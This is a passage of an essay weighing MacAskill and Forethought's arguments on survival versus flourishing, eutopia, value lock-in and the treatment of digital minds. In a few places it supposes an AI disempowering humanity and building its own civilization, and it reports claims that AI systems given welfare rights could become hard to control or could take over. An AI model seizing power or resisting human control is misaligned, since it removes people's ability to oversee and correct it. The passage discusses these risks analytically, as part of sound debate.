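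The formula also treats the two factors as independent. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and 19 percent flourishing, while a badly run world has a 38 percent risk and 1 percent flourishing. The averages are still 80 percent for survival and 10 percent for flourishing, but 95 percent of the catastrophes would happen in the badly run world, where they would destroy much less value. Preventing all of them would therefore add about 0.4 points, rather than the 2 points the formula gives.

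Another civilization might also take humanity's place. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilization eventually. Even if none on Earth did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50 percent. If those civilizations would be as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction might be worth 75 percent less than it first appears.

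He also thinks that fewer people will work on flourishing than on survival. Most people badly want to stay alive, so he expects them to do more about catastrophic risks as the evidence for them grows. Going by the value the US government puts on a life, Americans would pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone feels as strongly about whether people in a thousand years will make a subtle moral mistake. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, doubts that the wish to stay alive will prompt so much action, because people often fail to look after their own interests when that takes foresight. For example, they spend more on local sports teams than on research into aging, even though aging has killed nearly everyone who survived other causes of death.

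MacAskill admits that the weakest part of the case for working on flourishing is whether anyone can do much to improve it. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic by itself, but establishing rights for digital minds or rules for settling other star systems would require governments to act, and often to agree with one another.

### Why flourishing might be so low

A future in which everyone is rich and free might still achieve only 10 percent of the best feasible value. Forethought calls a future with at least 90 percent of that value a "eutopia". It argues that there is "no easy eutopia" because only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so humanity is unlikely to reach one without aiming for it.

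The treatment of digital beings is one of its main examples. If nearly everyone in the future is digital, and people own them as they own software today, the digital beings could be much worse off than they might have been, even if their owners are not cruel. Owning someone may also be wrong even if they enjoy their work. But giving digital beings full voting rights is also risky, because they would multiply quickly and soon outvote everyone else. Someone who thinks human values have special importance might regard that as the loss of nearly everything.

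Population ethics is similar, since the best population on the total view could be terrible on a critical-level view. A civilization can't avoid this risk by leaving the question open, because it will have some population either way.

Forethought suggests that the value of the future might be the product of several such factors. If there are five, and a civilization scores 0.9 out of 1 on each, it achieves 59 percent of the possible value. If it scores 0.9 on four of them but 0.1 on its treatment of digital minds, it achieves less than 7 percent, although its average score is 0.74. In Forethought's own version, each of the five scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then has about 3 percent of the possible value, and three-quarters of futures have less than 3.5 percent.

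This model fits some mistakes better than others. If a civilization designs every mind using the wrong theory of wellbeing, the mistake affects the value of every life, so multiplication makes sense. But if it mistreats a tenth of its digital minds, the other nine-tenths can still have excellent lives, and on the total view those lives keep their full value.

The factors may also be correlated. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might be wise about population too. If the five scores always rose and fell together, the average future would have about 17 percent of the possible value instead of 3 percent. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), Moorhouse points out that making the factors more correlated could greatly improve the future without raising the average of any factor.

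In the same discussion, Carl Shulman argues that if value depends on so many things going right, later people will still get most of them wrong, whatever we fix. Improving a future from a ten-billionth of its potential to a billionth, he argues, matters much less than protecting one that was on course to achieve nearly all of it. MacAskill replies that this depends on the number of factors. With five factors that average a half each, perfecting one doubles the expected value from 3 to 6 percent. With a hundred, perfecting one also doubles the value, but only to less than one part in 10²⁹. The argument for working on flourishing is therefore strongest if the future is fairly fragile but not extremely so.

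The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that scores between 0 and 1 cannot represent a future worse than nothing. A civilization that ignored the suffering of its digital minds might easily create such a future. The objection seems right, and it matters particularly for simulated lives because a model without negative scores leaves out cases where a larger population makes things worse.

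### Is a merely good future nearly worthless?

Suppose we had to choose between a guarantee of Forethought's common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy people, and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. MacAskill and Moorhouse say their intuitions strongly favor the utopia, but they think those intuitions are mistaken.

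Someone with an easier-going moral view would disagree, and might say that a world where people are happy and free to live as they choose has most of what matters, however many galaxies remain empty. Forethought replies that this view is surprisingly hard to turn into a theory. If value grows in proportion to the resources we use well, even a perfect society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Capping the value of the whole universe doesn't help much. The universe is so large that humanity would contribute only a tiny part of the total, and over such a small range the value of that contribution would still rise almost in proportion to its size.

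An easygoing theory would instead have to limit the value of what humanity adds. Forethought considers two ways of doing this:

- The theory could apply separate limits to good and bad things. If a common-sense utopia around one star is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, one star system of misery is enough to get halfway to the lower one. Misery in one part in 10²² of a civilization that filled the reachable universe could then rule out a mostly great future.
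- The theory could subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. This does make good futures easy to reach. But if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out a larger number of happy galaxies, adding one happy star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

These problems are real, but they don't settle the matter, because every theory of population ethics has some implication that most people find hard to accept. One such implication is that a 90 percent chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed utopia.

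People who are unsure which theory is right could average over them. Suppose someone gives equal weight to each of three views. The utopia has almost none of the best future's value on one view, which is unlimited, and 80 percent on the other two, which are limited. The average is 53 percent, which makes the utopia better than an even chance of the best future. Forethought objects that this method assumes the best future is equally important on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the unlimited view's influence to less than a billionth of its previous level, which Forethought finds absurd. Forethought also admits that nobody knows how best to compare the stakes across moral theories.

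MacAskill stresses that a future with a low percentage of the possible value isn't necessarily bad. Medieval peasants told stories about Cockaigne, a land of endless food and leisure, and might think that people in rich countries live there now. Yet we know our societies could be much better. In the same way, a future with 1 percent of the possible value could be far better than anything people have experienced.

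This answers the complaint that he thinks happy lives are worthless, but the percentages also determine which risks people should take. Forethought counts a future as nearly worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On a total view, a permanent utopia that never spread beyond the Milky Way would be well within that range. By this definition, humanity would have failed to survive in that utopia, even if trillions of people lived wonderful lives there.

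### Can anyone steer the far future?

A common objection to working on flourishing is that the effects of our actions fade. Extinction is permanent, but a law or a moral reform may make no difference after a thousand years. MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that new technology could make other changes last almost as long as extinction.

A government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of the original system in several places, and use them to check that later versions still had the same goals. Digital rulers would never have to die. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Designers could also create citizens who sincerely supported whoever was in charge. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the groups that settle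 them first could keep them indefinitely.

MacAskill also points out that people who work on AI takeover already assume that someone can influence the quality of the future. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilization, so a takeover is bad for the long term only if that civilization would be worse than ours.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that any power could keep its values stable and impose them everywhere forever. Even one that dominated Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. But values that lasted only that long could still matter, since on Newberry's figures a digital civilization in the Solar System would run about 10³⁰ lives in a billion years.

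*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes the better objection that, although choices made this century could have lasting effects, MacAskill has not shown that we can tell which effects would be good. People who never died might keep their prejudices forever, or they might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser than we are. A space treaty signed now might prevent a conflict or block a better treaty later.

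A commenter called JackM argues that promoting flourishing is still safer than promoting survival, because survival is good only if the future is. Ben West replies that it is hard to find anything that reliably promotes flourishing. For example, giving digital beings rights might protect them from harm but also leave humans powerless. MacAskill agrees that particular projects could backfire, and his main answer is to keep options open. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. He would rather aim for a society that can reflect and change course than for any particular ideal world.

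### Would later people correct our mistakes?

Future people will probably know more than we do and have very capable AI advisers. They may also be so rich that helping others costs them little. If they would work out what is best and do it, we could concentrate on making sure they exist.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons for doubt. Good advice helps only people who want to follow it, and many politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous. Assuming billionaires earn 5 percent a year on their fortunes, they give away only about 6 percent of that income. Even two people who accept the same theory, such as classical utilitarianism, might disagree about which experiences to fill the universe with.

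Past moral progress also depended on victims who could speak up. Enslaved people and women campaigned for their own rights, but chickens can't. Designers could make digital minds that never complained, whatever happened to them, and people who are never created can't object to being left out. The mistakes that matter most for a digital future may therefore be the ones later people are least likely to notice.

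Agreement may not be necessary if people with different values can trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants the greatest possible total welfare. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group could take every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought thinks trade is the most likely route to a mostly great future, although threats could spoil such bargains. Arguments like this persuaded MacAskill to raise his estimate for flourishing from below 1 percent to its current 5 to 10 percent.

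### Wait, protect or carry on?

Some philosophers think that nobody should create digital minds until we know how to keep them from suffering. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Thomas Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so, though new evidence could shorten or extend the ban. If a digital civilization would last about 2.5 billion years, as in Newberry's estimate, starting 25 years later would lose only about one in a hundred million of its lives. On the total view, the delay would be worthwhile if it made the remaining lives better by more than that fraction.

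The practical drawbacks of the ban could be greater. Some countries might ignore it, and then the least careful developers would create the first digital minds. It is also hard to say who is "knowingly" risking artificial consciousness when experts disagree so much about which systems could have it.

Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley propose a narrower rule in *Digital suffering* (2022). Developers would build advanced systems only if they could infer what those systems experience from how they function. They would then monitor the systems and keep them out of any state that indicates suffering. Their argument for this rule is similar to the one about replacing neurons. It therefore works only if experience depends on how a system is organized, which Seth doubts.

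Other people would create digital minds but give them legal protection. MacAskill considers rights not to suffer, to be switched off on request, and to be paid for work. He expects companies to train their systems not to ask for such rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. But he doesn't know how far the rights should go, and in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours he said he has "no clue what that good society looks like". He therefore wants early decisions about them to be temporary. These decisions could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a certain number of years, because a 20-year law would feel like 20,000 years to people who ran a thousand times as fast as we do.

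A few companies already have to decide how to treat systems that might have welfare. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026), Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective November 12. It covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, thinks AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer. In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026), he calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

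Suleyman's warning is about what developers teach their models, so it is a weak objection to a rule about how customers behave. It is a more serious objection to broad rights for AI systems. MacAskill agrees that giving AI systems too many rights too early could make humans more likely to lose control, but he also thinks that systems we treat well would have less reason to take over.

The model of surviving and flourishing gives a rough way to compare these dangers. If protecting digital minds lowered the chance of survival from 80 to 79 percent, it would still be worthwhile as long as it raised flourishing from 10 percent to more than about 10.13 percent. That is a small improvement if nearly everyone in the future will be digital, but the protections would have to last until those people exist.
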